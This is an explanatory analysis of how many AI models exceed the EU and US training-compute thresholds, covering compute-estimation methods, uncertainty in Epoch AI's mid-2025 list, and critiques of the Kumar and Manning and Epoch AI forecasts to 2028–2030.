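The best public count of models above 10^25 FLOP dates from mid-2025, when Epoch AI listed 33 models that it estimated had used at least this much training compute. It thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but could not rule them out. It rated only nine of the 33 entries as high-precision, because most developers of leading models do not publish their training compute and outsiders have to infer it from what they disclose.

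### Three ways to estimate training compute

The most reliable method works when a developer publishes a model's size and the amount of data it learned from. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation again, which adds 4 FLOP. The total is therefore:

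Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times the product of these numbers gives a training compute of about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. If a developer trains on the same data more than once, the token count includes every pass.

Many recent models use a design called mixture of experts, in which only some of the parameters are active for any one token. For these models, the formula should use the number of active parameters. If a model has 400 billion parameters but uses 40 billion per token, using the total in the formula would overestimate its training compute tenfold.

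The second method starts from the hardware:

Training compute ≈ number of chips × top speed of each chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of the chips' top speed that the training run achieves. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database, applies the formula to ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI published in 2020. OpenAI had reported that training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100 chip, which can perform 125 trillion operations a second. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, this gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

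OpenAI has not published what hardware it used to train GPT-4 or how long the run took. Epoch AI used second-hand reports of both to estimate the training compute at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. About 25,000 A100 chips would perform that many operations in 95 days at a third of their top speed.

Some developers report utilisation well outside the 30% to 50% that Epoch AI usually assumes. *EngGPT2* (2026), a technical report on a small language model, gives 21% for pre-training and as little as 8% for a later stage. Assuming 30% to 50% would have overestimated the pre-training compute by a factor of 1.4 to 2.4. In *Thomson* (2026), assuming 30% would have underestimated compute. The developers applied the hardware formula from the European Commission's guidelines, using utilisation rates measured on a smaller model, including 85% for one stage. Their estimate for the larger model was about 2.2 times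 as high as a flat 30% would have given.

Both models are far below 10^25 FLOP, and a run on tens of thousands of chips may behave differently. But for a model near the threshold, an error of this size can change whether it is counted, so Epoch AI prefers the first method when it has enough information for both. The hardware formula still gives a firm upper limit, because no run can exceed 100% utilisation. For the larger model in *Thomson*, that limit is 7.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so the model is below the European threshold whatever its true utilisation.

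Epoch AI can sometimes estimate training compute from the cost of a run instead of from hardware details. Comments from Anthropic suggest that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and Epoch AI uses this to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. The top of the range is nearly ten times the bottom, but the whole range is above the European threshold.

### Working backwards from benchmark scores

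If a developer discloses neither the data nor the hardware, Epoch AI can estimate a model's training compute from its scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of abilities such as mathematics or general knowledge. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute it already knows. It then finds the compute at which each curve gives the model's score, and takes the median across benchmarks.

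Better algorithms complicate this, because a newer model can reach the same score with less compute. A curve fitted to older models would therefore overestimate the newer model's training compute. To limit the problem, Epoch AI fitted the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family. It did not use the method for reasoning models such as o1, which also use a lot of compute when answering questions.

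To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data and estimated their compute as if it were unknown. For the last three rows of the table, it removed the whole Llama 3 family at once.

| Model removed | Known compute (FLOP) | Estimate from benchmarks (FLOP) | Estimate divided by known figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v2 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1.1 |
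| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^25 | 0.7 |
| Llama 3, smallest | 7.2 × 10^23 | 3.5 × 10^23 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3, middle | 6.3 × 10^24 | 2.0 × 10^25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3, largest | 3.8 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 | 1.2 |

The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The method wrongly put two models, Qwen-2.5 72B and the middle Llama 3 model, above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Five of the seven estimates were too high. Seven results from a few model families cannot establish a general bias, but they are a reason to trust benchmark estimates slightly above the threshold less than those slightly below it.

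### The 33 models and the 22 uncertain ones

To find candidates, Epoch AI reviewed recent releases by seven companies that it knew had enough hardware for very large training runs: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, NVIDIA and ByteDance. It also checked the most downloaded large models on Hugging Face and searched benchmark results for models that matched the weakest of three early models in this range, GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. For Chinese developers, it searched Chinese leaderboards and used the scores of models known to have used just under 10^25 FLOP as a lower bar.

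This search is well suited to finding high-performing models. If a little-known company trained a poorly performing model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI could easily have missed it, although the AI Act would still cover it.

Video models have no standard benchmarks, so Epoch AI compared their output with Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. Sora and Veo 2 beat Movie Gen in user preference tests and are on the list, while Kling and Seedance, two other strong video models, are among the 22 uncertain ones. The rest of the 22 either have an estimated range that includes 10^25 FLOP, or have a leaderboard ranking and a developer with resources that suggest a large training run nobody can confirm.

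The 33 models come from 12 developers. OpenAI has eight of them, Google six and Anthropic five. None of these 19 models has a high-precision estimate, so the count is least certain for the companies with the most models. The nine high-precision entries are from Meta, xAI, NVIDIA, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection AI and Zhipu AI, which published more about their models or their hardware.

Only two models on the list are above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The second figure is speculative, and Epoch AI thinks the true value is probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so Claude Opus 4 may be below the threshold. GPT-4.5 is the closest model below it, at 6.4 × 10^25, but that estimate is imprecise enough that the model might be above. The list omits Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025 and which Epoch AI elsewhere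 puts at about 5 × 10^26. With Grok 4 included, two models have well-supported figures above 10^26, and Claude Opus 4 is a possible third.

### How far the count could move

Epoch AI rates 14 of the 33 entries as low-precision. Eight of these have estimates between 1.0 and 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so any of them could be at or below the threshold if its estimate is 2.2 times too high. The eight are GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mistral Large, Mistral Large 2, Inflection-2.5 and Aramco's Metabrain.

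The factor of 2.2 comes from the benchmark test, so it strictly applies only to the estimates for Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo, and partly to the one for Mistral Large 2. The estimates for the other four models have different weaknesses. Inflection AI reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute for Inflection-2.5, which would be 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP and below the threshold. Epoch AI raised the figure to 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP because the model outperformed Inflection-2, which the company had reported training with that much compute.

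The remaining ten entries are speculative, and eight of them have no compute figure. Epoch AI includes Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, because it probably builds on a model at least as capable as Gemini 1.5 Pro and because Google had enough chips for such a run. The table gives the count under stricter and looser rules for accepting entries.

| Models included | Count |
|---|---|
| High-precision entries only | 9 |
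| High-precision entries and low-precision ones above 2.2 × 10^25 | 15 |
| The whole list except the eight low-precision entries near the threshold | 25 |
| The whole list | 33 |
| The whole list and all 22 uncertain models | 55 |

The count is very unlikely to be as low as nine or as high as 55. It would be nine only if every estimate for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were wrong, and 55 only if Epoch AI had misjudged all 22 uncertain models. It is more realistic to assume that errors are equally likely in either direction and typically about a factor of two. About two or three of the eight listed models near the threshold would then actually be below it. But if just one in eight of the uncertain models were above the threshold, the list would gain about as many as it lost. Errors in the compute estimates alone are therefore more likely to change the total by a few models than to halve or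 double it.

Other corrections could matter as much, such as removing the unfinished Llama 4 Behemoth and any repeat entries for GPT-4o's training run. Epoch AI also counts models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, whereas the AI Act's threshold is more than 10^25. Inflection-2 is listed at 1.0 × 10^25, so its legal status depends on the unrounded figure, which the company has not published.

The main compute figure in Epoch AI's database may omit some of the compute that counts toward the legal threshold. The figure covers pre-training, and fine-tuning has a separate column, but the European Commission adds the two together. A model listed at 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore exceed the threshold once fine-tuning is included.

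### What the database leaves out

Both published forecasts start from Epoch AI's list of notable models, which is larger than the list of 33 in one respect, since it covers all amounts of compute, and more selective in another. Under the criteria in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model is notable if it meets at least one of these conditions:

- more than 5,000 citations;
- a training cost of more than $1 million in 2023 dollars, or at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model to date, whichever is greater;
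- more than a million monthly users;
- the best performance at the time on a recognised benchmark or a task of real interest;
- comparable historical significance, or comparable importance in the judgement of Epoch AI's staff.

Almost every model near the frontier counts as notable, but many smaller ones do not. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Of these, 156 were notable, and only 84 of those had compute estimates. A forecaster who counted only the notable models with estimates would have found about a quarter of the known models above 10^23 FLOP, and the known models are only part of the total.

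The gap was much smaller at 10^25 because that was still close to the frontier, but it will probably widen as the frontier moves away. The cost criterion for notability rises with the cost of the most expensive training run. Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 FLOP run costs about $7 million. Once the most expensive model costs more than $700 million, a $7 million model will no longer be notable on cost alone. It would have to qualify by its citations, users, performance or importance, and an ordinary commercial model two or three years behind the frontier may not meet any of those criteria.

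Missing compute estimates are a separate problem from missing models. The database included 70 notable models from 2023 that involved a new training run, but only 44 had a compute estimate. The chart on Epoch AI's data page shows only models with estimates for the quantities plotted, so counting the points above 10^25 FLOP would miss models like GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which have no compute estimate but which Epoch AI believes are above the threshold.

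Epoch AI aims to add the most prominent new models to its database within days of release, but less prominent ones may take months. A count for the latest half-year is therefore usually too low, especially for thresholds well below the frontier. Some models never appear in the database. Rahman and colleagues often could not tell whether a commercial product contained the company's own large model or used one from OpenAI, and they had no way of knowing how many models companies had trained in secret.

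The definitions of subsets of the database can also change. In July 2026, Epoch AI described a frontier model as one in the top ten by training compute when it was released. By October, it had changed the definition on its data page to the top five. A count of "frontier models above 10^25 FLOP" could fall between two dates without any model leaving the database. A forecaster who compares counts from different dates has to check that the definition stayed the same.

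### Two unreliable counts from 2026

Epoch AI does not seem to have updated its list of 33 models. In late November 2026, its page had the same models, with Llama 4 Behemoth still marked as in training. Epoch AI's general database has grown to more than 3,600 models, but the accompanying text does not include an updated count of models above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP.

The trade website Tech Jacks Solutions has published two newer figures, but neither is usable. In April 2026, its *12 AI Models Now Exceed the EU AI Act's Systemic Risk Threshold* (2026) attributed a count of 12 notable models to Epoch AI. A few weeks later, *Frontier Compute Grew 44x Annually* (2026) gave a count of more than 30 and described this as an increase within 12 days. On 5 May, *EU AI Act August 2 Deadline* (2026) gave the count as 12 again.

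The figure of more than 30 is almost certainly old. Epoch AI used nearly the same words to describe its count as of June 2025, and the trade post says it had no working link to its source. The post also says frontier compute grows about 44 times a year, which looks like a misplaced decimal point in Epoch AI's figure of 4.4.

The origin of the 12 is less clear. Tech Jacks Solutions' *EU AI Act Systemic Risk* (2026) attributes it to the notable-models database. If so, someone may have filtered the database for models with well-supported compute figures, which would remove most OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models. But the 33 models on the mid-2025 list come from 12 developers, so the website may have reported the number of developers as the number of models. Either explanation is more plausible than 18 new models in 12 days. Epoch AI does not seem to have changed its method between the two figures,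 since when the second one appeared, its *Changelog* had no entry later than July 2025.

A forecaster who needs a current count would do better to make one from the database, which Epoch AI offers as a file and updates daily. According to DataHub, a site that republishes the data, the file of frontier models has one field for whether a model is estimated to exceed 10^25 FLOP and another for whether it may. The columns for lower and upper bounds and for the estimation method help separate firm entries from doubtful ones, and the base model column helps avoid counting a training run twice. The count should include models marked as above the threshold even if they have no compute figure. It should also use Epoch AI's own file rather than DataHub's row totals. DataHub gives about 21,600 rows for a database of some 3,500 models, probably because it counts every line of the longer notes as a row.

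Even a careful count will include some estimates that are much less certain than others. Epoch AI grades its records as confident, likely or speculative. The true value should be within a factor of about 3 of the estimate for confident records, 10 for likely ones and 30 for speculative ones, in 90% of cases. Its documentation uses GPT-4 as an example of a speculative record, which in principle gives a 90% range of 7 × 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP. But Epoch bases the grade on the least certain of three values (compute, number of parameters and amount of data), so the compute estimate may be more certain than the grade implies.

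### Closed models released in 2026

The largest gap in any current count is the leading closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 166, 164 and 162 on its capabilities index. In November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* included tests of two newer versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None of the five appears to have a public estimate of its training compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named the training run of Grok 4, then a year old, as the largest known.

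The benchmark method helps little with these models. Epoch AI calibrated it on models from around 2024 whose compute it knew, and excluded reasoning models. To extend the curves to 2026, it would need several recent models with both high scores and published compute, but the companies with the highest scores publish the least.

Developers' hardware provides some evidence of how many models could exceed a threshold. An NVIDIA H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, a 100-day run would need about 2,900 of these chips to reach 10^25 FLOP and 29,000 to reach 10^26. One of the largest AI data centres, which Amazon and Anthropic use, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s. A company could exceed the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days with about 4% of the capacity of a site like that.

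All the leading models of 2026 therefore very likely used more than 10^25 FLOP in training, and most of them probably used more than 10^26. We cannot tell from hardware how many separate training runs these models represent, or whether a company's smaller and cheaper models exceed either threshold. Epoch AI thought in 2025 that o1-mini, o3-mini and o4-mini were below 10^25 because they were small, but the small models of 2026 may well be larger.

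The only simple way to update the mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 is to extend its recent pace. Epoch AI found that developers announced roughly two such models a month in 2024. At that rate, they would have added 34 in the 17 months to the end of November 2026, for a total of 67. The real number is probably higher, since training runs of this size have become cheaper and more companies can afford them. But 67 is an extrapolation from old data, not an observed count against which to check a projection for 2026.

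## Projecting the count from the total compute spent on training

Kumar and Manning project how much compute developers will use to train released models in each year to 2028, divide it between large and small models in roughly the proportions of past years, and count the models above each threshold. The total limits the count because large models use so much of it. With 10^27 FLOP, developers could train ten models of 10^26 FLOP or a hundred of 10^25, but not both.

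Another option was to fit a standard distribution, such as a normal curve, to the sizes of past models and extend it into future years. Kumar and Manning decided against this because no standard distribution clearly fits the historical sizes. They also expected total compute to strongly limit what developers can build and to be fairly simple to forecast.

Kumar and Manning calculated the past proportions from 296 models released between 2017 and 2023 and listed in the notable-models database. The period starts in 2017, when Google researchers published the Transformer, the design behind most of today's leading models. Kumar and Manning left out 2024 because the database was still missing many of that year's smaller models, and they left out the AlphaGo family as outliers.

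### How fast AI compute grows

The forecast needs a growth rate for all the computation that goes into AI, and the two sources for it disagree. In the notable-models database, the total compute used for training grew 6.3 times a year from 2017 to 2023. If developers devoted a constant share of their chips to training, all AI compute grew at that rate too. The other source is Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within a few years. It gives a rate of 3.4 times a year. Kumar and Manning give this figure three times as much weight because the analysis behind it is more detailed:

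0.75 × 3.4 + 0.25 × 6.3 ≈ 4.1

The paper describes the weights as subjective. To represent uncertainty, the simulation adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about nine in ten of its growth rates are between 3.3 and 4.9, far below the historical rate of 6.3.

The 3.4 is actually Dean's projection for the leading AI company. He expects the computing power of all the world's AI chips to grow 2.25 times a year until the end of 2027, and the leading company's share of it to grow 1.5 times a year. (The 2.25 combines growth of 1.65 times in chip production and 1.35 times in chip efficiency. Kumar and Manning have these two the wrong way round, which does not affect the product.)

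Dean's figures for the other developers support applying one company's growth rate to all of them. He projects that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, the Chinese developers and the advanced-AI teams at Google and Meta will together go from about 23% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 to about 77% at the end of 2027, which is also growth of 1.5 times a year. A company can increase its share only if others lose some of theirs, but the losses here fall mostly on users outside this group, including the parts of Google and Meta that run recommendation algorithms.

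However, this rate could not continue through 2028. Developers who already had 77% of the world's AI compute could increase their share by a factor of 1.3 at most, so their compute could grow only about 2.9 times that year unless chip production sped up.

More recent evidence is closer to Dean's projection than to the historical trend. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the world's total stock will eventually grow at the same rate. Epoch AI also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic are expanding their compute faster than the industry overall, so developers' share of the stock is probably rising. If it rises as fast as Dean expects, their compute will grow about 3.75 times a year. The figure of 4.1 therefore seems a little high,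 but not unreasonable.

### How much of it trains released models

Kumar and Manning assume that developers use 40% of AI compute to train released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to answering users' requests, research experiments and other work. These shares also come from Dean, who estimated that OpenAI used 40% of its compute for training in 2024. He expects the leading company to use only 20% by the end of 2027, as it devotes more compute to automating its own research. Kumar and Manning consider that scenario too aggressive, so they keep the share at 30%.

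40% is much too high as a literal estimate for released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The other 90% went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and similar work. OpenAI also paid for compute to serve its users, so final training runs made up less than 10% of its total compute spending.

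This probably has little effect on the forecast, because Kumar and Manning appear to have based their starting total on known models. They put the training compute of all notable models released in 2023 at 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP. Their results for 2024 are consistent with a total of about 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 4.1 times as much. By contrast, Dean's figures imply that OpenAI alone used about 10^27 FLOP for training in 2024. If the starting total already covers only released models, the forecast depends less on the exact share than on how the share changes. With the drop from 40% to 30%, training compute grows by a factor of about 3.1 in 2027 instead of 4.1.

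### Dividing the compute between large and small models

For each year from 2017 to 2023, Kumar and Manning calculated the fraction of training compute used by models up to a given size, measured in training FLOP. In 2021, models of up to 10^21 FLOP used about 0.1% of the compute, and models of up to 10^22 FLOP used about 1%. On a log-log plot of this fraction against model size, the points for each year lay close to a straight line.

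If m is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest model, and A(m) is the share of compute that went to models of that size or smaller, the line corresponds to:

A(m) = m^k

The exponent k is the allocation gradient. The formula needs no other constant, because all models up to and including the largest together account for all the compute, so A(1) = 1.

If k is 1, models up to a tenth of the largest model's size get 10% of the compute. The other 90% goes to models within one order of magnitude of the largest. The table shows how the division changes with k.

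| Size relative to the largest model | k = 0.9 | k = 1.0 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth to the full size | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| One hundredth to one tenth | 11% | 9% | 7.3% |
| One thousandth to one hundredth | 1.4% | 0.9% | 0.58% |

In general, each of these size bands gets 10^k times as much compute as the band below it, which is about 8 times for k = 0.9 and 12.6 times for k = 1.1. The historical values of k seemed evenly spread between 0.9 and 1.1, so the simulation treats every value in that range as equally likely.

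The actual division of compute in 2023 was close to the middle column. The largest model was Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Models within one order of magnitude of it used 90% of the compute, and the next band used 8.6%. The paper's table gives 0.010%, 0.0010% and 0.00011% for the three bands below that, but these are fractions with a percent sign added by mistake. The first of the three used 1.36 × 10^24 of the total 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 1.0%, and the other two shares should be 0.10% and 0.011%. With the printed figures, compute appears to fall by a factor of 860 from the second band to the third, when it actually fell by a factor of about nine.

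When k is 1, each band contains about as many models as the band above it, because the lower band has a tenth of the compute and each model in it needs only a tenth as much. This probably doesn't hold for AI models in general, since far more companies can afford a small training run than a large one. It holds for the database partly because most small models are not notable enough to be included. Kumar and Manning acknowledge this and expect their median forecasts to be too low, especially for thresholds far below the frontier. A lower k would give more compute to small models, but they found no clear way to decide how much lower to set it.

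### How large the largest model is

The simulation also needs the largest model's training compute, because the division depends on size relative to that model. It gets this from the largest model share (LMS), the fraction of the year's training compute that went into the largest model. GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the database's compute for 2020. The share was 15% in 2022, when the largest model was Google's Minerva, and Gemini Ultra's figures imply 37% for 2023. One image-recognition model accounted for about 78% in 2018, which Kumar and Manning treat as an outlier.

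The largest model share (LMS) indicates how many models could use as much training compute as the largest one. If the largest model uses half of the year's training compute, the rest is enough for only one more model of that size. If it uses 5%, developers could train twenty models of that size in total.

Kumar and Manning illustrate the effect on the count with a year that has 10^30 FLOP of training compute and k = 1. With an LMS of 0.5, the largest model uses 5 × 10^29 FLOP and about five models fit in each band. With an LMS of 0.05, the models in every band are a tenth of the size, and about 56 fit in each band. The number of models per band is therefore inversely proportional to the LMS.

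Historical LMS values are mostly between 0.1 and 0.5. Kumar and Manning extended the range down to 0.05 because low values strongly affect the results. For 2025 to 2028, they also made low values more likely than high ones by using a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the LMS follows a bell curve. This gives a median LMS of about 0.158, compared with 0.275 if every value in the range were equally likely. They favored low values because they expect more companies to train models at the largest scale, as xAI, Inflection AI and Mistral AI had begun to do.

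That expectation is reasonable, but the data support it only weakly. The LMS fell between 2020 and 2022, rose in 2023 and fell again to about 0.1 in 2024, though the database was incomplete for that year. Treating every LMS value between 0.05 and 0.50 as equally likely would lower the median forecast for 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028 from 165 models to 137.

### From compute to a count

Kumar and Manning ran the simulation 1,000 times. Each run draws random values for the growth rate, k and the LMS, which determine the year's training compute, the size of the largest model and the compute available to each band. The simulation then fills each band with models of random sizes until their combined compute reaches or exceeds the band's share. It counts the models above each threshold and adds them to those from earlier years.

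For 2024, Kumar and Manning set the largest model's training compute to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4o, instead of drawing an LMS at random. The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with the 90% interval in brackets.

| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 23 (18–27) | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
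| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The simulation also produces a median of three models above 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028, and none above 10^29.

These intervals cover uncertainty about the growth rate, k and the LMS, but not about models missing from the database. Kumar and Manning suggest that the upper end of an interval may sometimes be closer to the truth than the median, because the missing models can only add to the count. They tested the method on the years 2020 to 2023, and the observed counts were within the 90% intervals.

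### A version to work out by hand

A short formula can reproduce these medians without a simulation. It is this reference's own simplification of Kumar and Manning's method and does not appear in their paper.

Let C be the year's training compute for released models and M the training compute of the largest one, so that the LMS is M/C. Assume that k is 1 and that model sizes within each band are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. A model is then as likely to be between 1 and 2 × 10^25 FLOP as between 2 and 4 × 10^25. The number of models in the top band, from M/10 to M, follows in three steps:

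1. The band gets 90% of the compute, or 0.9C.
2. The average model in it uses 0.9M divided by the natural logarithm of 10, which is 2.3. This comes to about 0.39M.
3. Dividing the band's compute by the average size gives 2.3 × C/M models, or 2.3/LMS.

The next band down has a tenth of the compute and its models are a tenth of the size, so it also contains 2.3/LMS models, as does every band below it. The number of bands between a threshold T and the largest model is log10(M/T), so for any threshold below M:

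New models above T in a year ≈ (2.3/LMS) × log10(M/T)

The median LMS of 0.158 implies 14.6 new models per order of magnitude each year. The simulation gives a median of 14 to 16 models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest model to date, which supports the assumption that model sizes within a band are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. If they were spread evenly on a linear scale, the average model would be larger and the band would contain only about ten new models a year.

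The formula gives somewhat lower numbers than Kumar and Manning's example with 10^30 FLOP. For an LMS of 0.05, it gives 46 models per band, while they give 56. Their numbers are higher because they approximated the average size in a band by the geometric mean of its limits, about 0.32M, which is below the true average for an even logarithmic spread.

The formula takes a starting count and the size of the largest model in 2025. The starting count is the simulation's median of 23 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024. For the largest model, 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP works well because it gives 22 new models in 2025, the same as the increase in the simulation's median. The method's other inputs give a similar figure of 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 15.8% of the 2025 total if the 2023 total of 1.35 × 10^26 FLOP grows by a factor of 4.1 each year. Grok 4's training run in 2025 was somewhat larger, at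 about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

After 2025, the largest model's training compute grows at the same rate as total training compute, as long as the LMS stays the same. It grows by a factor of 4.1 in 2026, 3.1 in 2027, and 4.1 in 2028. Growth is slower in 2027 because the share of compute spent on training falls that year.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model (FLOP) | 3.2 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^27 | 4.0 × 10^27 | 1.7 × 10^28 |
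| Orders of magnitude above 10^25 | 1.51 | 2.12 | 2.61 | 3.22 |
| New models above 10^25 | 22 | 31 | 38 | 47 |
| Total by the formula | 45 | 76 | 114 | 161 |
| Median in the simulation | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |

The size of the largest model was chosen to produce the match in 2025, so only the later years and the other thresholds test the formula. For the end of 2028, the formula gives about 80 models above 10^26 FLOP, 28 above 10^27 and three above 10^28. The simulation's medians are 81, 27 and three.

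The formula also shows how each assumption affects the result. Suppose total training compute in 2025 is 2.0 × 10^27 FLOP, which corresponds to a largest model of 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The table gives the number of new models that year for three values of the LMS.

| LMS | Largest model (FLOP) | New models above 10^25 | New models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 46 | 0 |
| 0.158 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 22 | 7 |
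| 0.50 | 1.0 × 10^27 | 9 | 5 |

If the LMS is low, many models exceed 10^25 FLOP but almost none exceed 10^26, because no developer trains a model much larger than that. A low LMS therefore raises the count only for thresholds well below the largest model's training compute.

Variation in the LMS could also explain most of the width of the forecast's interval. In the lognormal distribution that Kumar and Manning use, nine in ten values are between about 0.07 and 0.37. If the LMS stayed at the lower end of that range for all four years, the formula would give 294 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, compared with 91 if it stayed at the upper end. The simulation's full interval is 103 to 306. Its upper end is much further from the median than its lower end, as one would expect when the count depends on one divided by the LMS.

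If k is not exactly 1, each band contains 10^(1−k) times as many models as the band above it, or 1.26 times as many for k = 0.9 and 0.79 times as many for k = 1.1. The choice between these values hardly affects the count while the threshold is near the frontier. For 2025, they give 23 and 21 new models above 10^25 FLOP. By 2028, when the largest model uses more than 1,000 times the threshold compute, they give about 60 and 38.

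Extending the formula beyond 2028 requires assumptions that are harder to defend. If training compute kept growing by a factor of 4.1 a year with the same LMS, there would be about 280 models above 10^25 FLOP and 170 above 10^26 by the end of 2030. The largest model that year would use about 2.8 × 10^29 FLOP, more than 500 times as much as Grok 4. A lower growth rate for 2029 and 2030 would suit readers who doubt that developers could afford such a run.

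### Why the count accelerates

In the formula, the number of models per order of magnitude of training compute stays the same from year to year. The annual count rises only because the largest model moves further above the threshold. When training compute grows 4.1 times, the largest model's compute rises by 0.61 orders of magnitude. At 14.6 models per order of magnitude, that adds about nine models to the next year's count. The increase is about seven in 2027, when training compute grows more slowly.

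The number of new models above 10^25 FLOP therefore rises by a nearly constant amount each year. The simulation's medians imply 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028, which are increases of ten, eight and eight.

When the annual count rises by a constant step, the total grows roughly as a square. With n for the number of years after 2024, and ignoring the slower growth in 2027, the formula becomes:

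Total above 10^25 FLOP ≈ 23 + 17.5n + 4.5n²

For 2028, n is 4 and the total is 165. If developers instead kept adding 22 models every year, the total would be 111. If the total kept growing by the same factor as in 2025, when it nearly doubles, it would be about 340.

The simulation's median total grows by factors of 1.96, 1.71, 1.52 and 1.41 in successive years. Kumar and Manning call this growth superlinear but subexponential, meaning that the total grows faster than a straight line but slower than it would at a constant percentage rate. A regulator who saw the number of models double in one year and expected it to keep doubling would greatly overestimate later totals. A more accurate assumption would be that each year brings eight or nine more new models than the year before.

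The number of models above a higher threshold grows in a similar way, but later. Under the formula, developers are projected to release about 23 new models above 10^26 FLOP in 2027, close to the 22 above 10^25 FLOP in 2025. The total above 10^26 FLOP more than triples in 2026, from seven to 24, but only because it starts low.

### Two identical tables

Kumar and Manning also ran the simulation with other assumptions, and two of the tables are the same in every cell. One is supposed to show the results if developers use 70% to 90% of AI compute for training, as in the GATE forecasting model. The other is supposed to show the results if k is between 0.7 and 0.9. Both give a median of 221 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2028.

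The numbers almost certainly correspond to the higher training shares. Both tables give 46 models above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, twice the 23 in the main forecast. A lower k could not have doubled the count, because the threshold was then only 0.58 orders of magnitude below the largest model. Even with k between 0.5 and 0.7, the simulation gives 19 models for 2024, so a k between 0.7 and 0.9 should give about 21.

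A higher training share explains the 46 models in the tables. GPT-4o's 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP is about 6.9% of the 5.5 × 10^26 FLOP of training compute that the main forecast implies for 2024. With 6.9% as the LMS, the hand formula gives 19 new models, or 23 with the four already in the database at the end of 2023. If developers used 90% of AI compute for training instead of 40%, total training compute would be 2.25 times as large and the LMS would fall to about 3.1%. The formula then gives about 48 models, close to the tables' 46.

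The paper therefore seems to contain no results for a k between 0.7 and 0.9, and forecasters should not use 221 to judge how much a moderately lower k would raise the count. Kumar and Manning appear not to have posted a corrected version since April 2025. One caption also reverses the weights on the two growth rates. It attaches a weight of 0.9 to the historical rate of 6.3, but the counts below it are lower than in the main forecast, so the 0.9 must belong to the rate of 3.4.

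## Projecting the count from the largest training run

Epoch AI published the other detailed forecast in May 2025, about a month after Kumar and Manning's. It projects the largest training run of each year, estimates how many notable models developers will release, and assigns those models varying amounts of training compute below that of the largest run. In the median scenario, 235 models have exceeded 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030.

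The projection has six inputs. Epoch AI varies three of them to produce a conservative and an aggressive scenario, and holds the other three fixed.

| Input | Median assumption | Changes between scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cluster for the largest run | About $3 billion at the start of 2025, $200 billion in 2030 | Yes |
| Computing performance per dollar | Grows 1.3 times a year | No |
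| Length of the largest run | 100 days at first, growing about 13% a year | No |
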